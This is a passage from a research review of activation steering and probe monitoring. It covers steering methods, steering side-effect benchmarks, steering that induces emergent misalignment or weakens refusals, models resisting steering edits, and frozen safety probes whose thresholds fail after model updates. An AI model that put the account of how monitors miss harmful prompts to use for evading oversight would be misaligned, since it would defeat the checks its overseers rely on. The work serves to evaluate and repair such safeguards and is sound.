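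The reversals could mean that the conversation changed what the model believes. Its answers changed along with the readings, which supports this explanation. But the readings swung with each turn of the argument and partly recovered after one self-critical reply, which would be odd for a settled belief.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is more likely adopting a role suggested by the conversation. This explains the argument and the weak effect of stories. It also fits the similar results from live and replayed conversations, since both give the model the same role. Measuring the Assistant Axis in these conversations would show whether the model had also left its usual character.

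But adopting a role doesn't always change a model's truth representation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored the models' representations of false statements that each figure would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the score of these statements by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said much more than it changed the truth representation.

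The same study tested belief through behaviour, by challenging models after they had made false claims. Models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended the claims 14% of the time, compared with 56% for a model with emergent misalignment. The misaligned model's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities also rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play leaves a model's picture of the world largely intact, while emergent misalignment changes part of it. Running the same challenge after the chakras conversation would help show whether the model was playing a role or believed what it said.

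These findings seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma, which came from conversation alone. Sturgeon and colleagues established the character through a description or biographical facts, whereas the conversations with Gemma contained repeated claims about the subject of the test questions. The studies also used different models and probes.

### Did the probe measure factuality?

Third, the probe may never have measured factuality alone. The opposite-day result supports this for the original probe, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same weakness in many published probes. They prompted models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt. One probe's AUC was 0.901 when only the false answers followed the character prompt, but 0.328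 when the true answers did too.

They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on Llama 3.3 70B, so they tended to rate the answer that followed the instruction as the true one. The remaining probe ranked answers backwards in some of the other tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.976 when both followed the same character prompt. Better training data can thus produce a probe that remains accurate when the model is assigned a role, which suggests that some earlier reversals came from limitations of the probes rather than changes in the models' knowledge.

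This doesn't fully explain the reversals in Gemma. The robust probe was trained similarly, with opposite-day prompts instead of orders to answer incorrectly, and it still reversed. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts. If their probe stayed accurate through the chakras conversation, that would be good evidence that Gemma still represented the facts and the earlier probe had failed to detect them. If it reversed too, a change in the model would be more likely, though the probe could still have an unknown flaw.

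### Learning how hard to push

One way to avoid pushing every input equally hard is to learn the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and calculate the strength from the activation. For an activation $h$ and a steering direction $d$ at a given layer, the edit is

$$h'=h+(c\cdot h+b)\,d$$

Hsu and colleagues fit the vector $c$ and the constant $b$ separately for each layer, using ten example prompts and answers per task. They choose values that make the example answers more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed. If $c$ is zero, the method reduces to fixed-strength steering.

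They compared it with fixed-strength steering on 11 tasks, including translation, mathematics and refusing toxic requests. The table gives average accuracy, with 50 test prompts per task. The last column replaces the steering direction with a random one:

| Model | Fixed strength | Learned strength | Learned strength, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 65.6% |
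| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 46.5% |

The gains were largest for avoiding repetition and for step-by-step mathematics, at about 35 points each. Learning the strength hardly helped with positive sentiment, which steering at a fixed strength already produced well. A method that used a probe to decide when to steer did no better overall than steering all the time, so the benefit didn't come simply from leaving some activations unchanged.

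Good steering results are poor evidence that a direction still represents its concept, because random directions can also produce them. Random directions reached at most 36% with a fixed strength but did surprisingly well with a learned strength. In Qwen, random directions with a learned strength beat the real direction with a fixed strength. Learning the strength is a small form of training on the desired answers, so it can succeed even if the direction has no relevant meaning.

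### Staying within the normal range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest push that keeps an activation within the range typical of the desired behaviour. They collect activations from prompts where the model shows the behaviour and reduce them to the main directions of variation. They then measure distance from the average using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for more spread in some directions than in others. They set the limit at the distance that contains 95% of the examples.

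In one dimension, suppose the desired behaviour has an average projection of 6 and the limit is 2 units either side. In-distribution steering moves an activation at 3 up by 5 units and one at 7 up by 1, so both end at 8, the far edge of the range. It pushes that far because it is designed to have the strongest effect that still produces normal text. Capping with a floor of 4 would move the first activation to 4 and leave the second alone. In many dimensions, the push may miss the range, and in-distribution steering then moves the activation to the closest point it can reach.

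The method's steering score averaged 0.55 across six models and three tests with free-form answers. A score of 1 means that steering corrected every unwanted answer. Contrastive activation addition averaged 0.32 at a fixed strength of 1, but its text was slightly more predictable, a rough sign of fluency. MERA, an earlier adaptive method, averaged 0.18 and sometimes produced gibberish.

Part of the improvement may come from stronger steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the steering was on average 1.5 to 4 times as strong as with contrastive activation addition. Vogels and colleagues tried only one higher fixed strength, 1.5, which did slightly worse on average than a strength of 1.

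### Reasoning drift

A single direction may also be too crude for a task with several stages. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe weakly predicted reasoning failures (AUC 0.610), but fixed steering did not correct them. Across problems, the correlation between the probe's reading and the effect of steering was almost exactly zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, choose vectors according to what the model is doing. They use *reasoning drift* to mean that a model gets locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning. The reference is therefore successful reasoning, rather than the same model at an earlier time. The website Papernotes summarises the method of *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* as follows:

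1. Sort reasoning steps into eight functions, such as setting up the problem, calculating and checking. Use a dataset with 100 alternative continuations from each step to find which moves between functions tend to end in wrong answers.
2. For each move from function $i$ to function $j$, subtract the average activation of unsuccessful steps from that of successful ones. This gives a library of up to 72 steering vectors, $v_{i\to j}$.
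3. As the model writes, compare each token's activation with the average healthy and unhealthy activations for every possible move. If it is closer to the unhealthy one, the drift score $s_{ij}$ is its cosine similarity to that average. Otherwise the score is zero.
4. Add the vectors together, each multiplied by its drift score:

$$h'=h+\sum_j s_{ij}\,v_{i\to j}$$

For example, if an activation has a similarity of 0.6 to the unhealthy average and 0.5 to the healthy one, the method adds 0.6 times the matching vector. If the similarities are swapped, it adds nothing.

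In the diagnosis, replacing an early step flipped the final answer between right and wrong in more than 47% of cases, while later steps had much less effect. One common failure was starting to plan before setting up the problem. Steering raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 82.5% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 35.0% to 55.6% on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. A version of contrastive activation addition reached 45.0% on the AIME. The AIME figures are less certain because the test has only 30 problems.

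Most of the improvement depended on choosing the right vector. Randomising either the starting function or the target function left only a small improvement, and randomising both badly damaged reasoning.

### When the direction has changed meaning

Adapting the strength of a push can correct for a direction whose effect has reversed only if the strength can become negative and the reversal can be detected from the activation. Suppose that a push of $\alpha$ along a direction changes behaviour by $\alpha$ at the start of a conversation and by $-\alpha$ at the end. A method limited to positive strengths makes the later behaviour worse, whatever strength it uses.

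A learned strength can do better than a constant one because it can vary with the activation. Suppose one coordinate of the activation, $u$, is 1 before the reversal and −1 after it. A strength of $4u$ changes behaviour by 4 in both cases, because the strength and the effect change sign together. But if the training examples all come from short prompts, $u$ is always 1 and a constant strength of 4 fits them equally well. After the reversal, that constant would change behaviour by −4. Learned strengths can change sign in practice. Hsu and colleagues used a single direction per layer to steer two parts of one output towards opposite sentiments. However, their examples included the desired behaviour for each part, and a developer may not have examples of a reversal before it happens.

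In-distribution steering keeps activations within a range measured on earlier prompts. If a conversation changes what that range means, the method can keep an activation inside it and still produce the wrong behaviour. The reasoning method can switch between vectors, but each vector in its library is fixed, and its effect could also reverse.

*MetaSteer* (2026) replaces the fixed direction with a learned edit that varies with the context. The edit can follow a representation that rotates or reverses, provided the training data include such changes. Testing it would require questions with known answers on the conversation's subject, as in the chakras experiment. Developers can write such questions for a planned test, but a live conversation may move to a subject for which they have none.

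## 2024 to 2026: testing whether a correction works and what else it changes

An edit that restores the behaviour it targets can also change other behaviour. Preventative steering, for example, barely affected models' general knowledge but sometimes greatly changed how often they complied with harmful requests. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built broader evaluations of steering and found that a good result on one test poorly predicts results on the others.

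### What each test rules out

An evaluation should run three versions of the model on the same inputs: the reference model, the drifted model and the corrected one. Without the reference model, nobody can tell whether the correction fell short or went too far. Each test in the table rules out a different mistake:

| Test | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The behaviour has recovered, when only the projection has |
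| Several strengths (a dose-response curve) | The vector controls the behaviour, when one setting happened to work |
| Random directions of equal size | This direction matters, when any push of that size would do the same |
| Prompting and fine-tuning | The edit is worth using, when a simpler method works better |
| Unseen inputs | The correction works in general, when it fits only the prompts used to design it |
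| Cases the model already gets right | The model now distinguishes the cases, when the edit just favours one answer |
| Long conversations | The correction lasts, when only the first answer is good |
| Capabilities | The model behaves better, when it has become worse at everything |
| Harmful requests | Safety training is intact, when the edit has weakened it |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | The model is safer, when it refuses too much |
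| Removing the edit | The model itself has changed, when the improvement depends on the edit |

Tests on unseen inputs also have to cover side effects. Activation capping, for instance, preserved scores on four ability tests, but researchers had used those same tests to choose its settings.

The expected result of the removal test depends on the method. If developers subtract a vector as the model writes, the drifted behaviour should return when they stop. After preventative steering, the improvement should remain when the vector is switched off.

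### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways of changing a model's output. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while working a given concept into the answer. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

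$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $O$ is zero. A fluent answer that is full of baseball references but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, which have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 has a harmonic mean of 1.5.

Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the prompts and measured the result on the other half, so a lucky choice of strength could not inflate the final score. The average scores, out of 2, were:

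| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (learned low-rank edits to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, and the difference of means, the most common steering vector, scored about a quarter as high. So a developer should try prompting before editing activations. But these tests measured how well each method could add a topic, and the ranking might differ for removing a trait, which is what correcting drift usually requires.

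Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Because many latents have unreliable labels, they relabelled the latents using user-assigned tags from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A latent active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches among latents that strongly affected the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering then scored almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

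Poor labels and a single shared strength therefore explain part of the original result. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which they had found a good latent. A developer correcting drift can't choose the concept, and the trait that drifted may have no good latent.

### The usable range of strengths

A dose-response curve shows the range of correction strengths that change the target behaviour without serious side effects. In AxBench, stronger steering steadily reduced how well the models followed instructions, so this range had an upper limit.

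The range may be narrower in larger models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online post, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, a type of falcon, is an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The pattern was similar on two other questions, which were tested on only the three smaller models.

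This is weak evidence about steering in general. The vector came from a single pair of sentences, and readers replied that better methods might work on larger models. A well-known fact may also be unusually hard to override, which could explain why steering was difficult overall but less easily explains why it became harder with size. Still, even if some strength works in one model, there may be none that works in its larger successor, so developers need to measure the curve again.

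### Entangled behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. Their benchmark, originally called SteeringControl, covers nine areas of safety with 18 datasets. The researchers applied five steering methods to three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or, as a test of robustness, weaken refusal.

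For each dataset $d$, let $y_d$ be the score before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it, both between 0 and 1. *Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the target datasets:

$$\text{Effectiveness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{target}}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}$$

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. *Entanglement* is the typical size of the changes on the $m$ other datasets:

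$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{other}}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, their average change is zero, but the entanglement is 0.1 because squaring the changes keeps them from cancelling out. The measure also counts improvements as entanglement. This suits drift correction, where any departure from the reference state matters, but it doesn't show whether the side effects were good or bad.

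Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, worsened the most, by up to 76%. Weakening refusal reduced scores for commonsense moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning ability was much less affected, so a developer who tested only capabilities would have missed most of the damage.

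By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which edits activations only when the input resembles those that need correcting. It generally gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, but worked poorly for bias. The bias questions were probably too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so steering switched on too often.

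Siu and colleagues did not test steering that strengthens refusal, because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse all kinds of requests. Tests of whether a correction has restored refusals after drift therefore need to include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.

### The October 2026 suite

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. It uses the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench and many of the same concepts, but adds more tests of side effects. Eleven measures cover areas including fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness. Two of them record how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

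No activation steering method, at any strength tested, had a stronger effect on the target concept than prompting without also having larger average side effects. A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies the strength from token to token, improved the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 in the larger model, but it worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

An average of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 points out of 100 on every measure, or 44 points on three measures and none on the other eight. In an average, gains can also offset losses, which they can't in Siu and colleagues' measure of entanglement. So developers should set a separate limit for each side effect that matters to them.

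Steering could still produce stronger effects than prompting, and its strength is easy to adjust. Methods that learned their edits from examples of the desired output usually had a better balance than those that simply calculated a direction, such as the difference of means. But some of the learned methods, including A-PSR, needed more training data.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests the direction itself caused them, not just any small disturbance.

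They also built the edits from English data and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller model, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. All the figures are on a scale of 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Loss of relevance: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
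| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS (edits generated by a separate network) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Most methods still had the intended effect when the language changed. But relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English. With the difference of means, the concept gain was the same, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. If only the target behaviour on unseen inputs had been measured, the method would have appeared to transfer perfectly.

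Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they used to report its results, so the English figures may slightly overstate how well the methods work. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### Semantic specificity

A correction can look like improved reasoning when it only makes one answer more likely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) gives an example. Llama 3.2 1B had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it, and almost always answered that it followed. It therefore did well on questions such as whether "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but got every contradiction wrong, such as the claim that Alice is married to herself.

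Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. When they applied it only to the contradiction questions, accuracy on those rose to 100%. Other questions were unaffected because the vector was switched off for them. They then applied it to 500 questions of the kind the model already answered well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and 298 answers changed to "contradiction".

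The vector had captured the answer label, because nearly all the correct answers came from one kind of question and the incorrect ones from the other. Applying it only at the final answer produced the full improvement, while applying it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" worked just as well.

Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so this correction would have passed the usual comparison with random directions. A stricter control shuffles the "correct" and "incorrect" labels before calculating the vector. The shuffled vector also flipped the model's answers, even though it should have contained no information about which answers were correct. This probably happened because the activations differed mainly by answer label, so even a random split of the data gave a vector that pointed along that difference.

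Testing unrelated subjects wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because "contradiction" is not a plausible answer to a trivia question. Yuan and Vlachos therefore propose a test on related tasks with the same possible answers:

1. Find tasks on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to every question in those tasks.
3. Measure the new accuracy, and count how many errors give the answer that the vector favours.
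4. Accept the correction as a repair only if accuracy stays at or above 95%.

A vector that is too weak to do anything would pass this test, so the target behaviour has to be tested too. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but their table shows 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The table shows damage only at 1.5, the strength they chose, and at 2. If the results at the lower strengths also come from applying the vector to every question, a lower strength would have passed their test.

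### Steering that causes misalignment

Steering can also cause the kind of broad misalignment that a developer might want to correct. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and measured the average change in their activations. They then added this change to the original models' activations as a steering vector. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the original models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4.3% of the time. Steering raised this rate in all six models they tested, and raised it more than fine-tuning had.

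The effect depended on how they built the vector. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice also increased harmful answers, but vectors from fine-tuning on secure code caused no comparable rise. This control used the same procedure with harmless data, so it shows that steering with a fine-tuning vector is not harmful in itself. The layer also mattered, which may help explain why Syed saw little effect from adding a similar vector at the last layer.

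One model gave no harmful answers under very strong steering, but only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A fall in harmful answers therefore shows that steering has made a model safer only if the model can still answer coherently.

These tests used harmful requests, whereas researchers first identified emergent misalignment from harmful answers to harmless questions, so some of the increase may only reflect weaker refusals. Either way, testing the model without steering would have missed the increase, because steering doesn't change the weights. Developers need to run safety tests on the model as users will encounter it, with every edit switched on.

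### Endogenous resistance

A model can sometimes recover from steering while the steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this *endogenous steering resistance*. They asked five models to explain various subjects while amplifying a sparse autoencoder latent for an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. It started to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

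Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it may leave out other kinds of recovery.

To look for the cause, McKenzie and colleagues compared activations on answers that matched their questions and on answers shuffled between questions. They found 26 latents that responded differently. Setting these latents to zero cut the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating similarly active random latents did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 latents therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still happened without them.

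Reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart its answer, even if it doesn't detect the edit itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for a steered model in a matched test. Steering also made correction harder, with about 50% of attempts succeeding, compared with about 95% for the unsteered model.

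Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the text the model wrote next under steering, using a different scale from the one for whole answers. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to continue from, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after one of the model's own corrections. Relevant earlier text therefore helped the model resist steering, but a correction helped more. The wording of a correction may give especially useful context, or the correction may involve other internal processes.

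Resistance could protect a model from an attacker who can edit its activations, and it is easy to increase. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it went off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they were no more likely to succeed.

The same process could defeat a useful correction, because a model cannot reliably tell a developer's edit from an attacker's. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Its steering made answers irrelevant, which gave the model a reason to restart, while a good correction should make answers more appropriate. The risk may be greater when the corrected text clashes with the rest of the conversation, such as when an edit moves the model out of a character it has played for 20 turns. McKenzie and colleagues did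 not test steering for safety, so developers should check whole answers for a return to the drifted behaviour.

Their results also complicate the removal test. If relevant text helps a model stay on topic, corrected answers earlier in a conversation may keep its behaviour good for a while after the edit stops. The test should therefore include new conversations as well as ones that began with the edit on.

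### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on tutoring transcripts. The original model agreed with students' wrong answers 10% of the time, but the fine-tuned model does so 40% of the time. The developers plan to subtract a sycophancy vector as the model writes. They use the original model as the reference for this behaviour and want to keep the improvement in tutoring.

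The developers use one set of questions to build the vector and another to choose its layer and strength. They then fix those settings, write down the thresholds and run the final tests on 1,000 new questions for each rate, except in the conversation tests. The thresholds below are examples, and a company would choose its own according to the harm each failure could do:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
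| Agreement with wrong answers | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval is at most 15% | Above 15% |
| Strengths 20% below and above the chosen one | Agreement with wrong answers is at most 20% at both, with coherent text | Above 20%, or incoherent text, at either |
| 20 random vectors of the same length, and 20 from shuffled labels | None achieves more than a quarter of the real vector's reduction | Any does |
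| A reminder in the prompt, and a small corrective fine-tune | Neither matches the vector's reduction while passing the other tests | Either does, so the company uses that instead |
| New subjects and languages | Agreement with wrong answers is at most 20% in each | Above 20% in any |
| Agreement with correct answers (98% in the original model) | At least 95% | Below 95% |
| Last five turns of 200 conversations with 30 turns each | Agreement with wrong answers is at most 20%, with no more repetition than in the original model | Above 20%, or more repetition |
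| Knowledge, mathematics and tutoring tests | Each score falls by at most 2 points from the fine-tuned model | Any falls further |
| Compliance with harmful requests | At most 1 point above the original model | More than 1 point above |
| Refusal of harmless requests | At most 2 points above the original model | More than 2 points above |
| Vector removed, in new conversations | Agreement with wrong answers returns to between 35% and 45% | Outside that range, so something else changed during the tests |

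The confidence interval in the first row allows for chance. If the corrected model agrees with 12% of 1,000 wrong answers, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{1000}}\approx0.02$$

The upper end is then about 14%, which passes. A measured rate of 14% fails, even though it is below the threshold, because its upper end is about 16%.

The correction must pass every test, since a good mathematics score can't make up for weaker refusals. But a good correction with a 95% chance of passing each of 11 independent tests would pass them all only about 57% of the time ($0.95^{11}$). The developers should therefore estimate these chances beforehand and use more questions in tests where the expected result is close to the threshold.

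The last row applies because this edit works only while it is active. Passing that test means the vector caused the improvement, so the company has to keep it on. If the developers had used preventative steering instead, they would run all the other tests with the vector removed and require agreement with wrong answers to stay below the 15% limit.

Suppose the model now agrees with only 12% of wrong answers but also with only 81% of correct ones, and it passes every other test. The vector has made it more likely to disagree with students whether or not they are right, so the correction fails. The developers could rebuild the vector with equal numbers of correct and incorrect student answers in each group of examples. They would then need new questions for the final tests, because the old results would have influenced the new design.

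## June to November 2026: monitors that fail when the model is updated

Developers often fine-tune or replace a model but keep the monitor they built for the old version. In June 2026, Duan measured how often this fails and found that frozen probes usually stayed accurate after quantization but often lost accuracy after fine-tuning. Later work showed that a monitor can also fail while its AUC barely changes, because the scores move relative to the alarm threshold. Both problems can be repaired with few resources, but a repair for one may not fix the other.

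### The June 2026 benchmark

Duan tested four monitors on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One detected harmful requests, one personal information, and one high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal monitor, detected dangerous requests among safe ones that only sound dangerous. For each monitor, Duan trained five linear probes at each of six layers, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

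The probes then stayed fixed through twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. Six came from LoRA training on general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information, with each LoRA module tested both separately and merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA module on top of a quantized model. Duan planned 2,880 comparisons of AUC before and after an update, but completed only 2,520 because some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable.

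| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

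Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the LoRA module made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights rather than from how the developer runs the model. QLoRA looks worst, but Duan trained it only on safety data and averaged the LoRA results over three datasets, so the choice of data may explain part of the gap. The 2,520 comparisons come from only 21 updated models, so they amount to fewer than 2,520 independent tests.

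AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The personal-information probes were also the weakest initially, with a median AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes. Two of the seven fine-tunes had trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have changed the representation those probes read.

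Checking every monitor after every update takes time, so Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using facts available before the update, such as the layer and how well the probe separated the classes. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For language models absent from its training data, it was barely better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). The predictions can help developers decide which monitors to check first, but they can't replace checking the monitors.

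### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining a probe on the updated model works well, recovering a median 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases Duan tried, but it requires labelled examples. *Label-free realignment* avoids this by translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates:

1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled text, and record both activations at the probe's layer.
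2. Fit a map $A$ that carries each new activation close to the old activation for the same text.
3. When a new prompt arrives, apply the map to its activation and give the result to the frozen probe.

Duan does not specify how to fit the map. A common choice is least squares, which minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert A\,h_i^{\text{new}}-h_i^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose an update rotates a two-dimensional space by 90 degrees, moving two ordinary sentences from $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ to $(-1,2)$ and $(-3,1)$. The map that takes $(x,y)$ to $(y,-x)$ returns both to their old positions, and finding it requires no labeled text. If harmless prompts moved from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the same map returns them to $(1,0)$, where the old probe can classify them correctly.

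For a linear probe with weights $w$, the repair also adds no computation when the monitor runs. Since $w^\top(Ah)=(A^\top w)^\top h$, developers can calculate the new weights $A^\top w$ once and apply them directly to the new model.

Duan tried realignment on 216 comparisons. In 105 of them the probe did not need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The standard for a repair was lenient, requiring only that it recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

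Two controls support the result. In one, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. In the other, Duan fitted a map to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different texts. Both changes made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching activations for the same text.

Developers therefore need access to both models, or at least to the old model's saved activations on a set of texts. The repair also assumes that the representations of harmful prompts have moved in the same way as those of the texts used to fit the map. If fine-tuning has specifically changed how a model represents harmful requests, a map fitted only on ordinary text may not correct the change.

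### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose harmless prompts score 0, harmful prompts score 4, and a monitor raises an alarm at 2. An update lowers every score by 3, so harmless prompts score −3 and harmful ones score 1. Every harmful prompt still ranks above every harmless one, so the AUC remains 1, but the monitor detects nothing. If the update had raised every score by 3 instead, harmless prompts would score 3 and every prompt would set off the alarm. In both cases, moving the threshold by 3 in the same direction as the scores would restore perfect detection.

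In November 2026, Shire and Kim looked for this problem in public language models with up to 9 billion parameters (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*). They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to each model's successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, which gave 18 comparisons.

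The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes had failed by Duan's criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The table shows the most extreme case in each direction:

| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
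| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | About 1% to less than 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, the first update would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000, which developers would probably notice. The second update is more dangerous because the monitor misses almost two-thirds of harmful prompts while raising fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement. Only one of the 18 comparisons failed in this way, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

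Eight of the nine comparisons in the first group failed, as did three of the nine in the second. The first group started from base models, while the second consisted mostly of updates to chat models. But Shire and Kim also used different datasets and prompt formats for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failure rates.

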